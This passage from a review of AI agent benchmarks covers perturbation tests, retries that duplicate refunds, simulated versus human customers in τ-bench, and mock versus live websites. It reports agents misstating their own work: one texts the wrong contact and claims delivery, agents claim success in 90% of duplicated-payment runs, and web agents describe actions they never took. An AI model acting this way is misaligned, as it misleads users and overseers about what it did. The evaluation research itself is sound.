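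All eight open models did worse, with reported overall drops of 13 to 36 points. The six from the GUI-Owl family lost 13 to 25 points. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost the most, but the team took its clean score from the developers' own paper instead of measuring it again, so differences in set-up may account for part of the loss. The results for single perturbations are even less precise. Message notifications cut the average success rate of the GUI-Owl models from 73% to 13%, but each model attempted each task only once, and every score is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that there were only five tasks.

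The records of failed attempts are more informative than the averages. After the layout changed, agents kept tapping where a button used to be, sometimes dozens of times. When a tap didn't register, some carried on as if it had worked. One agent, asked to record an audio clip, followed a security pop-up into the phone's settings and never returned to the recorder. Liu and colleagues then added a check before each action to detect these patterns and attempt a repair. It reduced one model's failed tasks from 60 to 50 with perturbations and from 44 to 35 without them, so the perturbations had exposed weaknesses that also caused failures in the clean test.

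Dropped and delayed taps did the least damage to most of the models, because these models repeat an action by default when the screen doesn't change. Changes to the display did the most damage. In AgentRobustBench, by contrast, no model lost more than 5 points when its observations were perturbed, but those perturbations were limited to English typos and rewording.

It also leaves out changes in the language of requests. In the multilingual tool-calling experiment that Liu and colleagues cite in their paper on the four channels, GPT-5's error rate more than doubled from English to Chinese, and was 25.5% in Hindi and 20.0% in Igbo. DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 10.0% in English to 49.5% in Chinese, but only to 18.0% in Igbo. Models have far less written material to learn from in Igbo than in Chinese, so poor comprehension alone probably doesn't explain the errors. Liu and colleagues attribute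 them to models copying words from the request into parameters that the tool accepts only in English. A shop could translate those values before the call.

Training can also reduce the problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct examples, made the language of parameters much more consistent, and that reinforcement learning added little. Tool descriptions may also be multilingual. In *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, the average success rate fell from 68% with English descriptions to 55% when the descriptions were spread over five languages. Most of the drop came when the first language was added.

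*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) and AgentRobustBench differ on which channel matters most. *ToolRobustBench* tested seven models on 15,456 perturbed instances, and altered tool outputs did the most harm. AgentRobustBench's observation perturbations don't alter tool outputs. The ranking of the four channels therefore depends heavily on which perturbations a team puts in each, and a developer shouldn't skip testing observations just because one benchmark found perturbing them harmless.

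### Longer tasks and errors that look like answers

A single-turn test can't show how an early mistake affects later steps. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and three universities, uses 300 conversations that require 3,525 calls to 86 working functions. It adds complications such as strict formats, similarly named functions, advertisements among search results and error codes. The paper uses a language model to estimate which complications are likely for each function, so the selection is plausible but not based on measured frequencies.

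In one set-up, the agent receives a correct history at every step and faces one complication at a time. Irrelevant information lowered accuracy the most, from an average of 59.8% to 47.0% across ten models, and from 68.8% to 54.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet without extended reasoning. The headline reduction of 27.3% matches the drop divided by the lower score. Readers would probably expect the drop to be divided by the clean score, which gives 21%.

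In the other set-up, where complications and the agent's own mistakes accumulate over the conversation, the average decline was 34.3% and the worst was 63.2%. Some agents also changed the task to finish it. One user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged her, and the tool returned a notice that it could retrieve only recent messages. The agent texted the first person in the user's contacts instead of requesting fewer messages from the tool, then told the user that the message had been delivered.

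*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) also found that agents seldom crashed when a tool's reply was altered. More often, they confidently used wrong information, such as a week-old value. The software runs an agent with its real tools, records the replies and then repeats the run with one reply altered. It replays the recorded replies for matching calls and uses live tools once the agent does something new. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77.

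Fault injection is harder in long tasks because the agent's choices determine whether it meets the fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) triggers one fault about halfway through a conversation. Two of its fault types, a missing tool and a changed tool format, occur only if the agent then calls a particular tool, and they occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials. The analysis excludes all trials without the intended fault, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. That is reasonable for studying recovery, but an agent that has already gone wrong may never call the faulty tool. The remaining trials could therefore include too many that started well, and comparing them with all the clean runs would make the fault look less harmful than it is.

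### From sensitivity to expected losses

In AgentRobustBench's transition tests, an error follows the first call every time. Zhou and colleagues chose this rate so that every model would face the error at the same point. Because of this rate, a 30-point drop in the tests does not predict a 30-point loss in production.

A rough forecast of the loss in deployment is the drop multiplied by the share of tasks in which the fault occurs. If 0.5% of calls time out, a model with o4-mini's 8.5-point drop would lose about 0.04 points on tasks with one call. With 40 calls per task and independent timeouts, 18.2% of tasks would have at least one timeout, and the loss would be about 1.5 points if the drop were the same for each affected task. Expired credentials are different because, although they may be rare over a year, every call fails until someone renews them.

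Other studies use lower fault rates, but these are still high enough to make them stress tests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares no faults with a fault level of 0.2, and *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) varies the rate between 0 and 0.5 per eligible step. At 0.2 per call, 89% of tasks with ten calls would have at least one fault. A GitHub report shows that a fault has happened, but not how often. The shop could measure that frequency from its own logs, without issuing any extra refunds.

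### Retries that pay twice

AgentRobustBench gives full credit for retrying after any timeout. Retrying is harmless when the agent is looking up the capital of Brazil, but a second refund request can cost the shop another $80. If the first one timed out, the provider may never have received it, may still be processing it, or may have paid and lost the confirmation.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this directly in 25,930 runs with nine recent models from five providers. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Its tasks take several steps, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. LIMBO keeps a ledger of every action that took effect, so a duplicate action counts against the agent even if the final state looks right or the agent later reverses it.

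The obvious precaution is to look up the payment and repeat the request only if the payment is missing. When the service had acted and only its confirmation was lost, frontier models told to do everything exactly once created duplicates in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. Stronger models therefore handle this fault better, whatever the trend among small models in AgentRobustBench. But when the original request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs, rising to 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

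Li proves that more careful checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always completes the task within ten minutes when its first request is lost. To do this, it must resend the request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes, every lookup before then returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it and both requests take effect. Waiting works only if the delay has a known limit, and Li notes that few APIs document one.

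With an idempotency key, a label that lets the provider recognise a repeated request, an agent can retry a refund without checking whether the first request went through. If it did, the retry returns the original confirmation. If the first request is still on its way, the retry issues the refund and the original has no effect when it arrives.

Each refund needs a key that stays the same across retries but differs from the keys of other refunds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If a retry falls into the next window, it gets a new key and the shop could pay twice. If the window is long, two legitimate refunds with the same contents could count as one. The shop could avoid both problems by creating a numbered refund record before the first attempt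 and using that number as the key. For services without keys, the same paper recommends checking before each retry and describes the remaining risk as a "small window". When requests are delayed, that risk can be large, as in Li's 56% result.

When Li let every action that changes data accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Adding automatic retries in the software around the model reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. These rates, too, come from simulated services with injected faults, so they don't estimate how often deployed agents pay twice. The effect of a retry also depends on the tool's design. In LIMBO's billing service, repeating a refund has no further effect, but repeating a charge without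 a key takes the customer's money again.

Agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they duplicated an action, so a test that relies on their reports would miss most duplicates. Counting only duplicates would give a perfect score to an agent that never retries, even though it would leave customers unpaid. *RetryBench* (2026) records the agent's decision after a timeout and replays it in every hidden situation consistent with what the agent could see. A retry without a valid key counts as unjustified if it could have caused a second payment in any of those situations, even if the first request was actually lost and the retry succeeded.

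## Experiments that replace simulated users with people

In most of the experiments above, researchers altered tools, screens or the wording of a request. In τ-bench and many other customer-service tests, a language model also plays the customer. Two teams measured the effect of this user simulator by replacing it with people while keeping the agent, tools and scoring the same.

### How τ-bench scores a conversation

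*τ-bench* gives the agent database tools and a policy document. The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules from the policy, such as how many bags an airline passenger may check for free.

The simulator's instructions, which the agent can't see, describe who the customer is and what she wants. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and very brief. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the conversation by sending a stop marker.

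The reward is then

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. To earn the reward for Mei Davis, the agent must return the bottle, send the refund to her credit card, change nothing else in the database and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that did all this without waiting for her confirmation would break the policy but still score 1.

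This scoring is fast and needs no human judge. To make sure that each task had only one correct outcome, the benchmark's developers ran the task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation and reworded the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. The scoring also depends on whoever plays the customer following the instructions. If a person accepts a different lamp from the one in her instructions, the final database won't match the expected one, even if the agent did exactly what she asked.

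*τ-bench* also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. The database and instructions are the same each time, so the attempts differ only through randomness in what the agent and the simulated customer write. If simulated customers vary less than people do, pass^k probably overstates how consistent an agent would be in production.

### One agent, 451 people and 31 simulators

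Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each played the customers in the same 165 retail and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The team then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

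People wrote much less than GPT-4o did as the simulated user. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% contained a polite phrase, compared with 49%. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. One participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't identify the order. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

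Some simulators also gave away more information than people did. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear. For example, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers while giving the agent an email address.

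The most consequential difference between human and simulated customers may be how they respond to mistakes. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong trip, and the participant repeatedly answered "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the same customer and the agent pointed out that a reservation didn't match the trip, GPT-4o apologised but still asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation. The team chose these examples to illustrate a pattern, so the examples don't show how common such exchanges are. The team's counts of error reactions are also approximate because it searched all of a customer's messages for certain words, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

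The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators gave a higher success rate than people did, but 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so the typical gap is smaller than 14 points. Careless participants probably don't explain much of the gap, because the team used GPT-5 to keep only the conversations in which the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check against one researcher's labels, 34 of the 36 conversations that GPT-5 accepted were acceptable, but it also rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Some of the discarded conversations may also have resembled those of real, inattentive customers.

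### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined their comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

D1 to D4 cover communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is the average score across several measured habits. A habit with a value of M for the simulator and H for people scores 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

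To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level, they took the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. They then averaged these differences, weighting each by the number of tasks at that level. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of a conversation match the ratings people gave in a survey.

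The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the three groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index gives a lot of weight to style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as people, but an index of only 60.3, largely because it didn't write like a customer. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher index but also a higher calibration error, 0.119. A shop that wanted to predict its agent's success rate would therefore have more reason to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team recommends reporting the components separately.

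A later experiment found a more serious weakness in the behavioural part. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users who were working with agents on apps, games and documents. Some simulators had instructions to approve broken work, favour a particular agent or pursue a different goal from the original user's. The behavioural index detected none of the faults, and evaluation methods from three other studies detected five or six. The team's own suite detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults. These tasks were very different from τ-bench's, but a measure based on word counts and message lengths would also have trouble detecting such faults in a shop, such as a simulated customer who types like a person but thanks the agent for refunding the wrong order.

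### When the reward and the customer disagree

After each conversation, participants judged whether the agent had completed their task. They considered it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0, and judged 33% of those scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success after a score of 0 as after a score of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality hardly differed between the two groups.

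The database check is not necessarily wrong in all these cases. One survey option was that the agent had not completed the task because of a policy, which it had clearly explained. About 81% of the conversations with that answer scored 1, the score a correct refusal should get. The 33% probably includes many of these conversations.

Customers also have limited information. If the shop's agent refunds the wrong order and says the refund is complete, the customer may leave satisfied and discover the mistake only when she sees her bank statement. The participants could see some traces of the agent's tool use, but they had no reason to check the database. On the other hand, a score of 0 may mean only that the participant strayed from the instructions and the agent helped her with what she asked for. A developer needs both measures, and someone should read the conversations where they disagree.

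Replacing the survey with a language model doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, but slightly underrated how often the agent completed the task.

### Four countries and six levels of difficulty

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the choice of simulator matters by keeping GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake this 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

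They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the participants' tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by how many runs succeeded. They picked three tasks from each of the six groups, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so the simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was 50%.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This differs from its average with the simulator by only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

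Some of the error at the extremes could come from how the team selected the tasks. It used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to measure the simulated success rates. If the agent completes a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then count as a 0% task. In a second set of runs, even with simulated users, success would tend to rise on the 0% tasks and fall on the 100% tasks. This effect is less likely to explain the 21-point error at the 60% level, but each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

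The results also varied between groups of participants:

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

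The average for speakers of Standard American English almost exactly matched the simulated 50%, but the simulator was off by 11.7 points at a typical level of difficulty. The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was nearly 19 points among participants aged 55 and over, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries weren't significant.

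The experiment doesn't show that dialect alone caused the gap between the two American groups, because the team recruited only white participants for one group and only Black participants for the other, and participants classified their own dialect. Still, a shop that tested its agent only with a simulator couldn't tell that the agent served one group of customers worse.

### The direction of the error

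Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that most simulators made the agent look better than it did with people. Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions, depending on difficulty. The results are compatible, partly because the studies used different mixes of tasks. Seshadri and colleagues deliberately included as many hard tasks as easy ones. In the full retail set, the agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer, so easier tasks make up a larger share. Across the groups of younger participants, the simulator consistently overestimated success on the easiest tasks. A benchmark with many easy tasks would therefore tend to overestimate success overall. The studies also used different agents, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, which could account for some of the difference.

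*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a much larger drop. An agent fine-tuned on conversations with the default simulator succeeded in 29.5% of 116 live chats with people, while similar agents scored around 65% with that simulator. The 35-point difference also reflects other changes to the test. The chats covered a different selection of tasks, and the system ended a chat if the agent took more than 90 seconds to reply. The interface also encouraged difficult behaviour, with cards that suggested at each turn one cooperative reply and one that expressed doubt, withheld information or pushed back.

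The agent also isn't to blame for the whole drop in any of these experiments. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. In the conversations with people, they blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With the simulator, the shares were 40% and 49%. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Real customers can also be unclear, but they have no script to misread. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a simulator should reproduce which conversations fail and how, as well as the overall success rate. It found that simulated customers distorted the mix of agent failures, including how often the agent got stuck verifying the customer's identity.

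Four of the 31 simulators in the larger study were models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. The agent did worse with all four than with people. Their index scores were only 46.9 to 67.2, which suggests that they were not realistically difficult customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent instead of explaining the task it needed help with.

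### Attempts to make simulated customers more realistic

One remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Default prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
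| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended. But it also became far too uncertain, showed less emotion instead of more, and predicted the agent's success with people less accurately. The team tried only one prompt with one model, so it doesn't rule out that prompting could work.

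Seshadri and colleagues made a smaller change, telling GPT-4o to use polite phrases at most once or twice per conversation. This alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty. Calibration improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from a particular country improved calibration by 7.9 points for India and worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya. Tuning a prompt to match one group of customers may therefore make it match another group less well.

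Learning from recorded conversations has worked better, at least for style. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates instructions for simulated customers. The search favoured versions whose conversations resembled those of the participants in the 451-person study. For one simulator in the retail tasks, the average of the four behavioural scores rose from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. In a blind test, raters judged 80.4% of the new simulated customers to be human, about the same share as for real people, compared with 46.5% for the default simulator. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show that a more humanlike style does not guarantee a more accurate prediction of the success rate.

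### Paid participants and real customers

The people in all these experiments were paid to play a role, such as a customer whose lamp had arrived broken, and they lost nothing if the agent refunded the wrong amount. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. The agent might succeed more often with real customers, who know which order they are complaining about and have a reason to correct a mistake that would cost them $80. But real customers might also lie about the damage, argue with a refusal or give up after two minutes, which paid participants have little reason to do. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its agent on real users partly because users are difficult to imitate.

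The experiments with human participants also used τ-bench's tools and data. They are informative because they isolate the effect of the customer, but none of the agents encountered a lost confirmation or a provider's rate limit.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues nevertheless argue for keeping simulators because they are fast, cheap to repeat and suited to broad comparisons. They propose using simulators to compare agents on all tasks, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. They say developers should report whether the ranking of the agents and the main conclusions stay the same. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and, where possible, a demographically diverse group of people.

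Neither study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, since each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did compare rankings, using reactions from real users in their app-building sessions as the reference. Of the six simulators they tested, the one whose ranking came closest to the reference wasn't the one that behaved most like the users, so a developer choosing between agents should check directly how well a simulator ranks them.

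Such a check can require many conversations. In the invented shop example, agent A handled 62% of live requests correctly and agent B 55%. If each conversation is independent, the shop would need about 380 with each agent for a 7-point difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With 100 conversations each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points. That many conversations would be enough to detect that a simulator is badly wrong about an agent's success rate, but not to decide between two agents of similar quality.

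## Comparing scores on mock tools, real software and live services

The experiments with human customers kept τ-bench's invented shop and database. Other benchmarks use real applications, replicas of well-known websites or the live sites themselves. Agents' scores on these benchmarks often differ by tens of points. But the tasks, scoring and software around the model usually change along with the realism, so realism explains only part of most differences, and sometimes none.

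### How Toolathlon, WebArena and REAL are built

Toolathlon gives agents 604 tools from 32 applications, including the note-taking service Notion, the data warehouse Snowflake and Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. Li and colleagues prepared a starting state for 72 of its 108 tasks. In one task, the agent must find students' homework in an inbox, run each program and enter a grade in the course software, counting only each student's latest submission. The instructions are deliberately vague, as a busy user's might be. For example, the agent is told to update candidates' records from their résumés, but not what format to use or where to look up which jobs are still open. Each task has its own script to check the result.

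Each of these realistic tasks took four to six hours to implement, before several rounds of checking. Anyone who hosts the benchmark also needs accounts, access tokens and logged-in sessions, according to the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks. In the original tests in 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded in 38.6% of attempts and completed 20.4% of the tasks in all three tries. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting had reached 54.6% on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues maintain. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so this figure probably understates what current models can do.

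WebArena consists of six websites, including a shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum and a copy of the code-hosting software GitLab. Researchers run the sites on their own machines, so agents can post, buy and delete without affecting anyone, and every attempt can start from the same state. However, the range of sites is narrow and little goes wrong on them. Agents start logged in, and *WebForge* (2026) calls such environments "sterile" because they lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. In *WebHarbor*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran four agents with 4 billion parameters on 226 of WebArena's tasks, and the best succeeded in 28.8%. Frontier models are much larger, so this result doesn't show the best current performance.

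Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL* (2025), rebuilt 11 popular websites under names such as Omnizon and Staynb and wrote 112 tasks for them. They froze prices, availability and dates, logged the agent in beforehand and left out CAPTCHAs. A script checks the agent's changes by comparing the data stored in the browser before and after the attempt, and a language model grades answers to questions. Researchers can also switch on slow responses or errors, such as a ride-hailing site failing to find a driver, which they couldn't do on a live site. However, the copies lack everything that changes by itself on the original sites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models tested in 2025, scored 41.1%, and Anthropic's computer-use agent scored 42.9%. People with three minutes per task and no preparation scored 96.4%.

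### From 90% to 61% on live websites

Developers of several web agents had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted these figures in *An Illusion of Progress?* and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They ran six agents and had at least two people judge every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed 28% to 31%.

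Experiments by Xue and colleagues suggest that scores drop because WebVoyager has easier tasks and more lenient scoring. They say they wanted to minimise the gap between simulation and reality, but that gap can't explain the drop, because WebVoyager also runs on live sites.

Xue and colleagues tested how easy the tasks were with a simple agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a similar sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main experiment, they started each agent on the relevant website and told it not to use Google. WebVoyager uses a language model as its judge. When Xue and colleagues applied that judge to their own agents' attempts, its verdicts matched people's only 74% of the time with GPT-4o and 79% with the newer o4-mini. A major reason for the mismatches was that the judge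 read the agents' final answers, which sometimes described things the agents hadn't done.

The results by difficulty, all from live websites, support the same explanation. On easy tasks, which take a person at most five steps, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90.4% of the time and Operator 83.1%, close to the earlier claims. Across all six agents, the success rate fell by an average of 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks, and by another 15.4 points from medium tasks to those of eleven steps or more.

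Scores for the same model can differ widely even on the same live tasks. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 42.3% for GPT-5 on Online-Mind2Web, while a table in *WebHarbor* lists another team's result of 57.7%. The two teams used different software around the model, and the higher figure excludes invalid attempts, such as those that ended at a CAPTCHA. Excluding these attempts can raise a score substantially, because bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks when Wang and colleagues ran the benchmark. If every blocked task counted as a failure, an agent that solves 57.7% of the accessible tasks would score about 36%. The highest score in the *WebHarbor* table, 70.4%, also excludes invalid attempts.

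### The same agents on replicas and on the originals

A better test of realism runs the same agents on a website and on its replica. Wang and colleagues did this for the 15 WebVoyager sites, which are among the 153 they rebuilt for WebHarbor. AI coding agents wrote the replicas, and people compared them with the originals and asked for corrections. The human checks were necessary because, in a pilot with 26 replicas, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing.

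| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 points |

All four agents scored higher on the replicas, and their order stayed the same. The order would match by chance only once in 24 times, so the replicas are somewhat informative about the ranking. They are much less informative about the size of the differences. Orchard-4B beat GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on the live sites but by only 3.8 on the replicas. If the replicas had as many tasks as WebVoyager, a difference of less than about 5 points between two agents could easily be chance. A developer who saw only the replica scores would have little reason to prefer any of the top three agents. The gap between an agent's replica and live scores also ranges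 from 4.4 to 18.8 points, so no fixed correction would turn one into the other.

The table doesn't show that live sites are harder for agents to use. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower live scores to changed content and restricted access, and they found 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. If all of these counted as failures, an agent that solved 76.4% of the remaining tasks would score about 60%, which is below Qwen3-VL-235B's live score of 66.4%, so outdated tasks alone could produce a gap of this size. The live and simulated runs may not have been matched either. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score of 52.6% is the same as one that *WebHarbor* elsewhere credits to another team, which excluded invalid attempts. If the score comes from that team's runs, blocked access can't explain this agent's gap.

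### Emulators and physical phones

Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, tested a phone agent partly on real devices. Their final system attempted 87 AndroidWorld tasks on cloud emulators, 16 on Pixel 7 phones and 13 on the benchmark's standard emulator. It solved every task at least once in three tries and succeeded in 98.0% of attempts.

An earlier version had scored 79.4% on the cloud emulators and 93.8% on the phones, but the difference could come entirely from the tasks. Each task ran in only one of the three environments, and the team used the phones for tasks that needed Bluetooth or a clock the tester could set. To measure the effect of the phone, the team would have to run the same 16 tasks on an emulator as well. The results do show that the agent can also succeed on real phones.

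AndroidWorld's own software also prepared each phone for the task, which would not happen on a customer's phone. Pop-ups, changed layouts and missed taps had lowered the open models' scores by 13 to 36 points in AndroidReality, which used no physical phones. An agent's performance may therefore depend more on the state of the device than on whether the device is real.

### Changing the realism without changing the task

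Comparisons between benchmarks rarely isolate the effect of realism. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 needed an average of 26.8 turns of tool calls in Toolathlon, which uses real software, but 1.7 in ACEBench and 3.8 in part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which both use imitated tools. A lower score in Toolathlon may therefore be due to the real software, the longer tasks or vaguer instructions. More realistic tests aren't always longer. Tasks on the simulated phone in Gaia2 took 22.5 turns, while those in LiveMCP-101, which uses real tools, took 5.4.

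Some of Toolathlon's difficulty seems to come from its real software. In roughly 15% to 35% of attempts, depending on the model, a tool returned an extremely long reply, such as the full source code of a web page or everything in a database. Most models succeeded less often in these attempts, even though the tasks were often logically simple. A mock tool that gives short replies wouldn't reveal this weakness. However, the long replies may not have caused the lower success rates, because a model that writes careless queries will receive more long replies and probably make other mistakes too.

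Wang and colleagues made one realistic change to WebArena by switching off the automatic login and giving agents the account details in the task. The success rates of their four small agents fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points, or about 4 to 11 tasks out of 226. The loss is modest, but its cause is clear because the websites and goals stayed the same.

Changing the software around the model can have a much larger effect. On 306 tasks in WebHarbor's replicas, GPT-5.5 succeeded 26.9% of the time when it controlled the browser through a simple loop of looking and clicking, and 79.7% of the time inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with browser tools. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 26.4% to 1.0% with the same change. Tests using only the simple loop would have made the two models look about equally good.

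A similar problem may explain a puzzling result in REAL, where OpenAI's computer-using model scored 7.1% and Anthropic's agent scored 42.9%. On the live sites of Online-Mind2Web, Operator, which OpenAI built on its computer-using model, beat Anthropic's agent by 5 points. The two tests used different tasks and possibly different versions of the agents, but OpenAI's model is unlikely to have fallen so far behind in REAL just because the sites were replicas. A more plausible reason is the way each team connected the model to the browser.

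A fair comparison for the online shop would therefore test several agents in both the mock and the production copy, keeping each agent's software, tasks and scoring the same.

### The scorer as part of the environment

A score also depends on how success is judged. When people played τ-bench's customers, the automatic reward sometimes passed attempts they considered failures and failed attempts they considered successful. WebArena's original scoring rules have the same problem. Xue and colleagues quote results from AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded attempts that people checked by hand.

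| Agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

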